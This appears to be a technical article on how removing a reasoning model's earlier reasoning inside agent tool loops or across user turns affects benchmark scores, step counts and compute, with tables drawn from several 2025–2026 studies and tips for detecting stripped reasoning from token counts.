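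To reconstruct the prompt, the developer must use the same template and settings as the server and put the reasoning in the field that the template reads. DeepSeek V4 has no such template, so the developer has to run DeepSeek's script instead. A record of the tokens the server processed is more reliable than a reconstruction. Terminus-2 can save all the prompt tokens for each step if `collect_rollout_details` is turned on, and the developer can convert them back into text.

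If the phrase is in the logged request but not in the prompt, the template or the server removed it. If it isn't in the request, the framework or a gateway removed it, and logging the messages on both sides of the gateway will show which. yxlao's proxy can save complete requests. If the client supports DeepSeek's API, a quick first test is to run a task with two tool calls through that API. A 400 error shows that the client drops the reasoning field, but a client that fills the field with empty strings may also pass.

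Token counts are useful when the developer can't see the prompt. Most APIs report the length of the prompt and of the response. Within a tool loop, the next prompt should be about as long as the previous prompt, the model's response and the tool result put together. Suppose a coding agent has reached step 6:

| Part | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Prompt at step 6 | 12,400 |
| Reasoning at step 6 | 1,650 |
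| Visible text and tool call at step 6 | 250 |
| Tool result | 700 |
| **Expected prompt at step 7** | **15,000** |

If the API reports about 15,000 tokens at step 7, the reasoning from step 6 has arrived and no older reasoning has disappeared since the previous request. If it reports about 13,350, the count is short by the 1,650 tokens of reasoning from step 6, so something is stripping that reasoning. Sending an empty `reasoning_content` string prevents the error but gives almost the same low count.

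A fault like Claude Code's produces a different prompt token count. If the reasoning at step 5 was 900 tokens long and the server keeps only the latest reasoning, the 1,650 tokens from step 6 replace those 900, and the prompt comes to 14,100 tokens. If the shortfall is larger than all the reasoning in the latest step, older text is missing too, perhaps because of compaction or because the client removed the tool definitions from a DeepSeek V4 request.

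Small differences in token count are normal because the template adds control tokens around each message, so the check needs steps with at least a few hundred tokens of reasoning. It would be hard to use on DeepSeek's weather example, where the first passage has only 22 words. It works with Claude because Anthropic counts any thinking it keeps as input, but the developer must include cached input in the total.

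If the reasoning at step 10 is as long as at step 1 and starts by working out the whole task again, the model may not have its earlier reasoning. Repeated tool calls with identical arguments are another sign, unless the agent has a good reason to repeat them, such as rereading a file after editing it. Logging reasoning length and repeated calls at each step makes both patterns easy to find. Neither pattern is proof, since *DeepSeek-V3.2* notes that the model often checks its own work unnecessarily and produces very long runs, even in tests that put tool results in proper tool messages.

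To find out whether the loss matters for a particular agent, the developer can run the same tasks with and without the earlier reasoning. The model, tools, settings and context limits should stay the same, and each task needs several runs because results vary by chance. For the runs without reasoning, the developer can delete the field from each request on a self-hosted model, but would have to send empty strings on DeepSeek's API to avoid the error. The developer should compare prompt lengths before looking at the scores. If the prompts are the same length in both versions after similar steps, the framework was dropping the reasoning even in the runs meant to include it, so equal scores don't show whether the reasoning helps.

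The tasks should include sessions that have been resumed after a long break, compacted, or moved to a different provider, because frameworks tend to fail in these situations. The tasks should also run on the same software version that users have.

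## How much performance is lost when reasoning is stripped

Published estimates of the loss range from zero to 51 points, partly because researchers removed reasoning from different parts of the conversation. Most of the experiments strip it between tool calls, as a faulty agent framework does. One large study strips it only from earlier user turns, as the published templates for MiniMax-M2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 do by design. A small loss in that study would not mean that a client can safely drop reasoning between tool calls.

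### MiniMax's figures for M2

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a test in which MiniMax removed reasoning inside the tool loop by stripping the thinking blocks from earlier turns before each call to the model. The figures probably come from this test, although MiniMax published them before the paper, in a blog post of 3 November 2025.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Points lost |
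|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| τ²-Bench | Conversations with a simulated user | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | Search and other agent tasks | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

In the post, MiniMax doesn't say how many times it ran each benchmark, how much the scores varied, which agent framework it used or how many steps the agent could take. These details matter most for the smallest difference, 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is 11 of its 500 tasks. If MiniMax ran each version once, the margin of error on that difference would be about 6 points either way, treating the two runs as independent samples. Comparing results task by task or averaging repeated runs would narrow it. MiniMax averaged four runs in its later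 software tests and may have done so here too.

The larger losses are much less likely to be due to chance. BrowseComp has more than 1,200 questions, so if the full set was run, the 12.6-point loss would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The 23-point loss on τ²-Bench would be well outside the margin of error even with only 100 conversations per version.

It is less clear which reasoning produced the 23-point gain on τ²-Bench, because the simulated user writes several messages in each conversation. If MiniMax used M2's published template, which drops reasoning from earlier user turns, the whole gain comes from reasoning inside the tool loop. If it kept the full history, as it advises in its post, some of the gain may come from reasoning in earlier turns, and people who run the open weights with the published template won't get that part.

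The BrowseComp runs may not have kept all the reasoning either. When MiniMax tested M2.7 on this benchmark, its agent deleted all replies and tool results whenever the conversation filled 30% of the context window. If the M2 test worked the same way, the model kept its reasoning only until the next reset, and the 12.6-point difference could understate the benefit of keeping it.

The 2026 technical report gives no figures for this test, but it describes the gains as "particularly large" on tasks such as deep search and software engineering. The BrowseComp result fits that description, but SWE-bench Verified had the smallest gain of the five benchmarks, at 2.2 points. MiniMax may have other software results, perhaps from M2.5 or M2.7, but this is the only published evidence of a software gain in M2.

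### Coding agents solve as many tasks but take longer

An independent test also found that deleting a DeepSeek model's reasoning had little effect on the number of software tasks it solved. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and deleted reasoning inside the tool loop. They used Mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell, and Trae agent, which also has a file viewer and an editor. In the most severe test, the software replaced the reasoning from each step with a one-line note before the next call to the model.

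| | Mini-SWE-agent | Trae agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved with the full history (mean of five runs) | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| Tasks solved with all earlier reasoning deleted | 75 | 77 |
| Median steps with the full history | 31.5 | 42.5 |
| Change in median steps after deletion | +105% | +35% |

Neither agent solved fewer tasks without the earlier reasoning, and the small increases could be due to chance. But the typical Mini-SWE-agent run grew to about 65 steps and the typical Trae run to about 57. Both agents reread material almost twice as often. The model also wrote more reasoning at each step, up to five times as much. DeepSeek had described the same kind of repeated work, but had not measured it, when it abandoned R1's rule.

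The agents could take the extra steps because the limit was 200 per task. An earlier study of the same 100 tasks used a limit of 50. More than half of the stripped Mini-SWE-agent runs would have reached that lower limit, though some would already have had a working repair. A developer who sets a tight step or time limit could therefore see failures that didn't occur in this experiment.

The study's 100 tasks were also too few to detect a loss as small as MiniMax's 2.2 points. The study replaced the reasoning with a note indicating that something was missing, whereas a faulty framework drops the reasoning without leaving a note.

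A more serious uncertainty is what the researchers deleted. They divide each step into reasoning text, tool calls and tool results. "Reasoning text" could mean the separate reasoning field, the visible explanation a model writes before a command, or both. If the agents never passed the reasoning field back, it was missing even from the runs with a "full" history, and a self-hosted V4 model would have given no error. The longer runs show that the deleted text was useful, but not that it was all of the model's reasoning.

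Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues also tested deleting only part of the reasoning or deleting it later, as did *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026). These approaches usually reduced performance less than deleting all the reasoning immediately.

### Questions that need several sources

Stripping reasoning inside the tool loop clearly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. In *Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026), an agent opened paragraphs from a numbered list with the titles hidden and could make up to 12 model calls.

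After two calls, the researchers continued each run in two ways from the same history. One continuation kept all earlier reasoning. The other replaced all of it, including the reasoning from the first two calls, with an empty reasoning block.

| Model | Questions | Correct, reasoning kept | Correct, reasoning dropped | Points lost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 122 | 47 | 30 | 13.9 (5.7 to 22.1) |
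| Qwen3-8B | 165 | 64 | 42 | 13.3 (6.1 to 20.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88 | 39 | 19 | 22.7 (11.4 to 33.0) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 195 | 41 | 23 | 9.2 (4.1 to 14.9) |

Qwen3-30B-A3B lost about half of its correct answers when its reasoning was stripped. The history still contained the paragraphs it had opened, but not its conclusions from them or its plans for what to read next. In a repeat of the test, Qwen3-8B lost 11.0 points. The repeat used almost the same questions, so it confirms that the result is stable but provides little evidence about other questions.

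The scores cover only questions on which the agent was still working after two calls. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that excluded 112 of the 200 sampled questions, many of them presumably easy. The average loss over all 200 would be smaller, since stripping can't affect a run that has already ended. Still, all four intervals exclude zero. These results are the strongest independent support for MiniMax's finding that stripping reasoning hurts performance on search tasks.

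### Simulated experiments and an unexpected gain

Wisznia and colleagues found no clear loss for Qwen3 models in ScienceWorld, a text simulation in which an agent carries out school science experiments. The two continuations began after five calls, and each run could make up to 30 calls in total.

| Model | Tasks | Completed, reasoning kept | Completed, reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 126 | 17 | 18 |
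| Qwen3-8B | 103 | 16 | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 119 | 19 | 18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 | 7 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 88 | 3 | 20 |

In a second run with its reasoning kept, Qwen3-8B completed 19 tasks instead of 16. Chance therefore moved the score almost as much as stripping did. A real loss is still possible, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of 10.2 points to a gain of 2.0. The model also completes only about one task in seven, so its score can't fall far.

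Qwen3.7-Plus, a hosted model that did much better in the same simulation, completed 91 of 159 runs with its earlier reasoning and 87 without it. Extra computation may have offset some of the harm from removing reasoning, because three of the four smaller Qwen3 models used 1.7 to 1.9 times as much computation without their earlier reasoning.

The gain for gpt-oss-20b is larger than chance would explain, with an interval of 10.7 to 29.3 points. The prompt format could explain part of it. The researchers formatted each action as a final answer and each result as a user message. Harmony, the model's official format, drops reasoning that came before a final answer, so it would never produce the history that gpt-oss received when its reasoning was kept. But format alone doesn't explain the result, because the same model lost accuracy on HotpotQA with similar custom prompts.

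Long runs may also give a model more chances to copy its own mistakes. In one ScienceWorld run with the reasoning kept, Qwen3.7-Plus wrote the same 371-token passage at calls 60 and 66, including a plan to move a cup to the sewer.

In a simulation with Qwen3-8B, giving the model the wrong earlier reasoning was worse than giving it none. It completed 6 of 111 tasks when its earlier reasoning was replaced with passages of similar length, mostly from other runs, compared with 14 with its own reasoning and 14 with none.

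The Qwen3 models also had custom prompts. Tool results were sent as user messages, and Qwen3's published template would have stripped all the earlier reasoning in that case. The findings therefore show how the models behave with and without that reasoning, but the loss may differ in an agent that uses proper tool messages.

### Mathematics with a code interpreter

In *DeepTool*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested stripping reasoning inside the tool loop on mathematics and science questions. They trained small Qwen models to alternate between reasoning and running code, then compared a version that kept its earlier reasoning with one that kept only the tool results.

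Keeping the reasoning improved the score on all seven benchmarks. On AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%. Each score averages eight attempts per problem, so the difference is ten more correct answers in 240 attempts. The relative gain was 16.3% on AIME 2025, 11.2% on GPQA-Diamond's science questions and 3.2% on MATH500, where scores were already higher.

Ten answers alone would be weak evidence, but the results point the same way on seven benchmarks, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. The models were trained on examples that included earlier reasoning, so removing it also gave them an unfamiliar kind of history. A model trained on examples without earlier reasoning might lose less performance.

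### Conversations with tools

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* reports that moving from Chat Completions to the Responses API and passing back earlier reasoning raised the score on the retail tasks of Tau-Bench (the predecessor of τ²-Bench) from 73.9% to 78.2%.

GPT-5's 4.3-point gain on the retail part of Tau-Bench probably comes from reasoning inside the tool loop, because GPT-5 predates the models that receive reasoning from all user turns by default. The gain is about five of the 115 retail tasks in a single run. MiniMax M2's 23-point loss on τ²-Bench is more than five times as large. The two companies tested different models on different versions of the benchmark, so M2 may depend more on its earlier reasoning than GPT-5 does, or the tasks may differ in how much they need it.

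The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) also tests tool calls in conversations, and each of its multi-turn tasks includes several user requests. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping reasoning raised BFCL scores by about 3–5% for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, though the paper's summary gives the range as 2–5%.

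It isn't clear whether Liu and colleagues removed reasoning inside the tool loop. Their definition of a turn includes model responses that don't follow a new user message, which suggests that they stripped reasoning at every step. But their example shows the prompt after a second user question, and all the missing reasoning comes from the model's work on the first question.

Chance could also account for part of the gain. The results are averages over three random seeds, the starting values that determine a model's random choices. In a separate test with ten seeds, multi-turn scores varied by up to about 3%, which is as large as the low end of the gain.

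### Removing reasoning from earlier user turns

*Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) removed reasoning only from earlier user turns. It kept all reasoning in the current tool loop because some providers reject requests without it. The study therefore doesn't measure what happens when a framework strips reasoning after each tool result.

The researchers ran eight open models on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, each with two to eight user turns. Five models had 794 tasks and three had 200. Each model ran with three random seeds under each of three conditions, and BFCL's official checker scored the results without information about the condition:

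- *Retention* keeps the reasoning from every user turn.
- *Cross-turn deletion* removes the reasoning from every user turn before the current one.
- *Mid-session deletion* removes the reasoning from the first 40% of user turns, rounded down, and keeps the rest.

In the last turn of a five-turn session, cross-turn deletion removes the reasoning from the first four turns. Mid-session deletion removes it from only the first 40% of turns, rounded down, which is two turns in a five-turn session and none in a two-turn session.

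The table gives the percentage of sessions that passed. The last column compares retention with cross-turn deletion, and a negative number means the model did better without the old reasoning.

| Model | Retention | Cross-turn deletion | Mid-session deletion | Points lost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 0.5 | 14.7 | 51.3 (47.2 to 55.3) |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 16.5 (13.1 to 20.1) |
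| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 27.8 | 23.8 | 1.3 (−1.3 to 3.9) |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.4 | −0.1 (−4.3 to 4.1) |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 40.5 | 39.2 | −0.2 (−3.0 to 2.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 34.9 | 36.2 | −0.5 (−3.2 to 2.2) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 37.4 | 35.4 | −3.1 (−5.8 to −0.4) |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 4.9 | 3.1 | −3.9 (−5.1 to −2.9) |

Model size doesn't predict the loss. Of the three 32-billion-parameter models, one lost 51.3 points and the other two hardly changed. Li and colleagues conclude that each model version needs its own test. Their data support this for the two models that collapsed, whose large losses appeared with all three seeds.

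Baichuan-M2 passed only 3 of 573 sessions when reasoning from earlier turns was deleted. Its earlier tool calls and results were still in the prompt, so forgotten facts alone probably don't explain such a complete failure. The model may be unable to work with a history in which earlier answers have no reasoning. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that old reasoning helps some models stay on track more than it helps them remember facts.

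R1-Distill-14B improved when its old reasoning was removed, from 17 passes to 92, out of more than 1,800 sessions in each condition. It still failed about 95% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of how removing reasoning affects a model that can do the task.

In an earlier run with 40 tasks and three seeds, GLM-Z1-32B lost 10 points when reasoning was stripped, falling from 53.3% to 43.3%. In the full study, it lost only 1.3 points. A developer who tests stripping on a few dozen tasks could easily see a 10-point loss or gain by chance.

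None of the eight models is a current flagship from MiniMax, DeepSeek or Z.ai. The two GLM-Z1 models are older than GLM-4.5, and R1-Distill-14B is a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The study is therefore limited evidence about DeepSeek V4 with tools or GLM-5.4, which by default receive reasoning from earlier user turns and might depend on it more.

### Compensation, looping and quiet failure

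Li and colleagues also examined the tool calls and found three ways in which models behaved after losing reasoning.

When a model compensates for missing reasoning, it repeats work and still succeeds. On one task, Qwen3-8B needed 6 calls with its reasoning and 410 with the reasoning from earlier user turns removed. The Qwen3-8B study offers only thin evidence for this pattern, however, because on another task the model needed just one extra call, and the share of sessions with a repeated identical call rose only from 44.4% to 46.1%. The longer runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash are better evidence because they involve 100 tasks and two agents.

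The researchers label a model as looping when the share of its sessions with a repeated identical call rises by at least 30 percentage points. For R1-Distill-14B, mid-session deletion raised the share from 16.8% to 66.4%, and in one session the model listed the same directory 418 times. Removing all the reasoning from earlier user turns raised it only to 22.7%. Mid-session deletion may have caused more looping because it left a mixture of turns with and without reasoning, rather than a consistently stripped history. An agent that switches from Claude to an open model partway through a session can produce a similar mixture, since Claude's reasoning can't be passed to the open model.

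A failure is quiet when performance falls by at least 15 points but the share of sessions with repeated calls rises by less than 10 points. On one task, Baichuan-M2 normally reached the right result in four calls, but after its reasoning was deleted, it changed to a different directory and stopped. GLM-Z1-9B repeated calls in 7.8% of sessions after deletion, down from 15.0%. A log of repeated calls or an alarm for unusually long runs would therefore miss this kind of failure.

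### Why two studies disagree about Qwen3-8B

Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B gained about 3–5% on BFCL when it kept its reasoning, while Li and colleagues found no gain on the same benchmark. The results most likely differ because the two studies didn't compare the same prompts.

Li and colleagues passed every request through each model's official chat template. If they used Qwen3's published template unchanged, it removed the reasoning from earlier user turns even in the condition meant to retain it. All three Qwen3 models would then have received the same prompts in both conditions, and any difference in their performance would be random variation.

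The results fit this explanation. The changes for all three Qwen3 models were within 3.1 points of zero, and only the 14B model's interval excludes zero, by a small margin. In a further test, the researchers deleted between 0% and 100% of Qwen3-32B's old reasoning, and its success rate stayed between 53.0% and 56.5%. They interpret this to mean that the model copes equally well with any amount of deletion, but the result would be the same if the template had already removed all the old reasoning.

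The study's three validity checks cover the scoring program, the random seeds and the number of tasks, but not the finished prompts. The study may have used a modified template without describing the change. Comparing the prompt lengths under retention and cross-turn deletion would show whether it did.

The studies may also have removed different parts of the reasoning. Li and colleagues always kept reasoning from the current tool loop, whereas Liu and colleagues may have stripped it at every step. If they did, a drop in Qwen3-8B's performance would be consistent with its 13.3-point drop on HotpotQA.

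Other differences in the test setup could easily hide or create the disputed gain of a few points, and two of them had larger effects than that. Liu and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's multi-turn score from 22.7% to 37.2% by adding a few instructions to the system prompt. Putting the whole history into a single user message, instead of separate messages, lowered scores by about 6–8%.

Until someone checks whether the two conditions produced identical prompts for the Qwen3 models, Li and colleagues' results for those models are weak evidence that old reasoning is unnecessary. The prompts for Baichuan-M2 and GLM-Z1-9B must have differed, because those models' scores changed far too much between conditions.

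### Results by type of deletion

A negative number in the last column means the model did better without the reasoning. The percentages from Liu and colleagues appear as points.

| Reasoning removed | Source | Model | Test | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the tool loop | MiniMax | MiniMax-M2 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 |
| Inside the tool loop | MiniMax | MiniMax-M2 | BrowseComp, GAIA, xBench | 6.0 to 12.6 |
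| Inside the tool loop; possibly earlier user turns too | MiniMax | MiniMax-M2 | τ²-Bench | 23 |
| Inside the tool loop | Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | −2.4 with both agents; runs 35% and 105% longer |
| Inside the tool loop | Wisznia and colleagues | Three Qwen3 models, gpt-oss-20b | HotpotQA | 9.2 to 22.7 |
| Inside the tool loop | Wisznia and colleagues | Four Qwen3 models | ScienceWorld | −0.8 to 3.9 |
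| Inside the tool loop | Wisznia and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | ScienceWorld | −19.3 |
| Inside the tool loop | He and colleagues | Small Qwen model trained for tool use | AIME 2025 | 4.2 |
| Probably inside the tool loop | OpenAI, as reported by The Decoder | GPT-5 | Tau-Bench, retail | 4.3 |
| Unclear | Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B | BFCL, multi-turn | About 3 to 5 |
| Earlier user turns only | Li and colleagues | Baichuan-M2-32B, GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL, multi-turn | 51.3 and 16.5 |
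| Earlier user turns only | Li and colleagues | GLM-Z1-32B, Ling-mini-2.0, R1-Distill-14B | BFCL, multi-turn | −3.9 to 1.3 |
| Earlier user turns only, if the template kept them under retention | Li and colleagues | Three Qwen3 models | BFCL, multi-turn | −3.1 to −0.2 |

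## When earlier reasoning can be dropped, and what keeping it costs

Stripping reasoning lowered some models' scores by more than 20 points and had no visible effect on others. To predict which will happen, a developer needs to know what the earlier reasoning does for the next step. It may contain a conclusion that appears nowhere else in the history, such as the argument for ruling out a file. It may spare the model from working something out again. Or it may just keep the history in the form the model was trained on, regardless of what the reasoning contains. The right precaution depends on which of these applies, because a client can copy a conclusion into a file but can't change the form of history a model was trained on.

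### Fresh reasoning and kept reasoning

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) measured the benefit of reasoning before each action separately from the benefit of keeping that reasoning afterwards. Their agent manages four files, each either locked or unlocked. It has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave a report file locked at the end. The first message lists which files are locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips one file's lock and announces which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. The full record of commands and announcements stays in the prompt, so the agent can always work out the current state, but only by combining several events.

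The table shows how often an attempt to move or delete a file broke the rule about locked files.

| Model and length | No reasoning | Reasons at each step, old reasoning dropped | Reasons at each step, old reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 8 steps | 22.8% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8 steps | 15.2% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 steps | 28.5% | 4.6% | 1.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from fresh reasoning. For Qwen3-8B over eight steps, fresh reasoning cut violations by 20.9 percentage points, and keeping the old reasoning cut them by another 0.5, which could be due to chance. Over sixteen steps, keeping the old reasoning cut violations by 2.8 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.1) and raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 66.7% to 74.7%. An agent is therefore more likely to need its old reasoning in long tool loops.

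Qwen3.5-9B also completed more tasks when it kept its reasoning, even over eight steps (65% instead of 53%). Its violations hardly changed, so they can't explain the gain, but it locked the report file at the end more often. The old reasoning may have reminded it to do this, although Mouseli and Moayedi did not check whether the reasoning mentioned that step.

Keeping earlier reasoning also made new reasoning shorter. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters per step without its earlier reasoning and about 3,600 with it, at a similar error rate. Much of the longer text was probably repetition. The change was smaller for Qwen3.5-9B, from about 1,200 characters to 800.

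Old reasoning helps much more when the model doesn't reason at the current step. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions and had Qwen3.5-9B answer each one directly. It broke the rule 39 times when the history held only the earlier commands, and 5 times when the history also included its earlier reasoning. Keeping just the visible text of its replies worked equally well (4 times), because most of those replies included a short explanation. There is therefore good reason to keep what the model wrote at harder steps if a client switches thinking off for easy ones, as GLM's turn-level thinking allows.

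A kept conclusion can also become outdated. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted in an earlier reply that a file was unlocked, and a later announcement locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 31 cases when its notes were still in the prompt and in 10 when they weren't. With the notes still there, fresh reasoning only reduced the number from 31 to 21.

The experiment probably understates the value of old reasoning for a real agent. The history in the experiment is short and complete, whereas a coding agent may have summarised or deleted the tool results that its reasoning was based on. Mouseli and Moayedi also had to write the kept reasoning into the prompt as plain text, because Qwen's template would have stripped it from inside think tags.

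### What an empty history does to new reasoning

Some models stop reasoning when their history contains no earlier reasoning. In a further test, Mouseli and Moayedi wrote the whole history as plain text instead of in Qwen3-8B's chat format. When the history showed only commands, the model wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning at 87% of steps. Adding the earlier reasoning lowered that share to 13% and violations from 17.7% to 7.6%. In its normal chat format, the model reasoned at every step with or without the earlier reasoning.

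Wisznia and colleagues saw an even sharper drop in a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Its median reasoning fell from 380 tokens per call to one when empty think blocks replaced its old reasoning. The model completed no tasks with or without the old reasoning, so this result can't show how removing it affects success. Most of the Qwen3 models instead did more work without their old reasoning.

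The think tags around earlier reasoning can matter as much as the reasoning itself. In the ScienceWorld simulation, Qwen3-8B typically used 1.4 times as much computation when empty think tags replaced its earlier reasoning, and 7.3 times as much when the tags were removed too, though it completed more tasks without the tags (21 of 107 instead of 15). In another test, Wisznia and colleagues kept only the first ten tokens of each old passage. The typical run then used 0.84 times as much computation as with all the reasoning, compared with 1.59 times when the blocks were empty, and the model completed 20 of 111 tasks instead of 14. Ten tokens can't contain much of a plan, so part of the benefit apparently came from a history in which each step visibly began with some reasoning.

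This is another reason to avoid the empty-string workaround for DeepSeek's 400 error. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned more, not less, when a short note replaced its earlier reasoning.

### When the conclusion is already in a file

*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* reports that old reasoning matters while a conclusion exists nowhere else. Once the agent has written the conclusion into code or a file, or a tool result has confirmed it, the reasoning becomes replaceable. The researchers examined 265 points in 31 tasks that DeepSeek V4 Flash had worked on. The model later repeated, extended or revised its reasoning at 67.3% of the points where some conclusion existed only in the reasoning, compared with 36.2% of the points where everything was also recorded elsewhere. Comparing points within the same task reduces the difference to 19.8 percentage points (interval 1.0 to 37.1).

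They also changed the history directly, starting from a fixed point partway through an office task:

| Reasoning left in the history | Score |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.872 |
| Only the latest passage | 0.872 |
| All except the latest passage | 0.760 |
| None | 0.675 |

The latest passage of reasoning seems to have been enough, presumably because a model tends to restate its current plan as it works. In a second test, the agent had already written the relevant code to disk. Clearing its reasoning then left the score at 0.759 but raised the amount of new reasoning from 1,289 to 3,222, an increase that a developer looking only at the score would have missed.

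Tool results can play the same role. When an error message was still in the history, the agent went straight to editing the code in all nine runs. When the researchers hid the message, the agent ran another command in all nine runs and got the same error.

The explanation is plausible, but these scores are weak evidence for it. Another run that deleted all the reasoning from the office task scored 0.815 instead of 0.675. This 0.14 difference between two versions of the same deletion is larger than the 0.11 lost by deleting only the latest passage. The tests also cover very few situations.

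### When deleting everything raised the score

One result in the same paper seems to contradict its explanation. On 80 tasks from WorkBuddyBench, a benchmark of long computer tasks, deleting all earlier reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's average score from 62.7 to 71.8. The paper's own method scored slightly higher, at 73.8. It uses a second model to judge how predictable the paragraphs in each passage of reasoning are, then removes about 80% of them, starting with the most predictable. The researchers also ran this method on all 260 tasks in the benchmark.

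| Domain | 80 tasks, reasoning kept | 80 tasks, all deleted | 260 tasks, reasoning kept | 260 tasks, selective deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 69.1 | 69.2 | 77.0 | 70.6 |
| Office | 78.9 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 77.6 |
| Security | 44.2 | 67.4 | 47.8 | 70.7 |
| Web | 58.5 | 68.5 | 72.1 | 69.9 |
| Average | 62.7 | 71.8 | 69.9 | 71.8 |

Security and web tasks account for 8.3 of the 9.1 points gained by deleting all earlier reasoning. The web gain may be mostly due to an unusually low starting score. With its reasoning kept, the model scored 58.5 on the 20 web tasks in this set, but 72.1 on the full benchmark and 71.0 on a separate set of 40 tasks. On the full benchmark, selective deletion lowered the web score slightly.

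The security gain is harder to dismiss, since selective deletion raised that score by about 20 points or more on all three task sets. But it hides losses on the 200 non-security tasks, where selective deletion lowered the average by about 4.4 points, and a coding agent would have done better if it had kept its reasoning.

The baseline run, with the agent's reasoning left intact, may also have scored low by chance. It averaged 62.7 on these 80 tasks, 67.5 on the set of 40 and 69.9 on all 260. Some of that variation comes from the choice of tasks, but all seven ways of deleting reasoning beat the baseline on the 80 tasks. Even randomly removing 5% of the reasoning tokens raised the score by 5.3 points and cut total token use by more than half. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* attributes such effects to "trajectory amplification", in which a small change to the history alters the agent's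 next action and then everything that follows. A baseline run that happened to be long and low-scoring would produce the same pattern. Repeating the baseline several times would distinguish between the two explanations.

For code, deleting all the reasoning changed the score by 0.1 points. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues likewise found that the same model repairs as much software without its old reasoning. But deleting reasoning can reduce the amount of work on some tasks and increase it on others. Total token use fell by 63% on WorkBuddyBench, while the coding agents took more steps.

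### Conversations without tools

The evidence for keeping reasoning across user turns is weaker when the model only talks. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, tested Qwen3.8-Flash in four kinds of simulated conversation, with reasoning from earlier user turns either dropped or preserved. In a third version, they presented the conversation to the model as a tool loop, in which everything the model said was a tool call and the other person's reply was the tool result. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs of each benchmark.

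| Outcome | Old reasoning dropped | Old reasoning preserved | Preserved, conversation as a tool loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a social goal (score) | 8.19 ± 0.12 | 8.01 ± 0.23 | 8.66 ± 0.04 |
| Emotional support (0 to 4) | 1.69 ± 0.02 | 1.61 ± 0.003 | 1.90 ± 0.003 |
| Charity donation obtained ($) | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.02 |
| Buyer's negotiation margin | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.57 ± 0.02 | 0.73 ± 0.01 |

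Preserving the reasoning in an ordinary conversation lowered the outcomes for social goals, donations and emotional support, and improved the outcome for negotiation. The falls in social goals and donations were no larger than the variation between runs. The fall in emotional support and the gain in negotiation were both small but clear. Negotiation presumably improved because the price planned earlier stayed in the context. Reasoning became shorter in the social goals and donation settings and longer in the other two.

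The tool-loop version did best on all four, with 35% to 62% fewer reasoning tokens per decision than ordinary conversation with preserved reasoning. Both versions kept the old reasoning, so keeping it can't fully explain the difference. Qwen3.8-Flash may use old reasoning better when messages are arranged as they were in its agent training. But the tool format also changed the model's behavior, for instance making it more willing to end a conversation. Chen and colleagues can't separate these effects. Their results fit DeepSeek V4's rule, which keeps old reasoning only when a request includes tools.

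### The computing cost of a kept passage

Wisznia and colleagues worked out what keeping reasoning costs in arithmetic operations. A language model does two kinds of work for each token. It passes the token through its weights, which costs the same wherever the token stands, and it compares the token with every earlier token in the prompt, which costs more as the prompt grows. In the simplest version, the cost of a whole run is:

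```
C = cN + βQ
```

`N` is the number of tokens the server processes, counting a token again each time it is processed. `Q` is the number of token pairs it compares. `c` is the compute needed to pass one token through the weights, and `β` is the compute needed for one comparison. The ratio `P* = c/β` is the context length at which comparisons take as much compute for a new token as passing it through the weights. It is about 124,000 tokens for Qwen3.6-27B, 24,000 for Qwen3-8B, and 7,000 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token.

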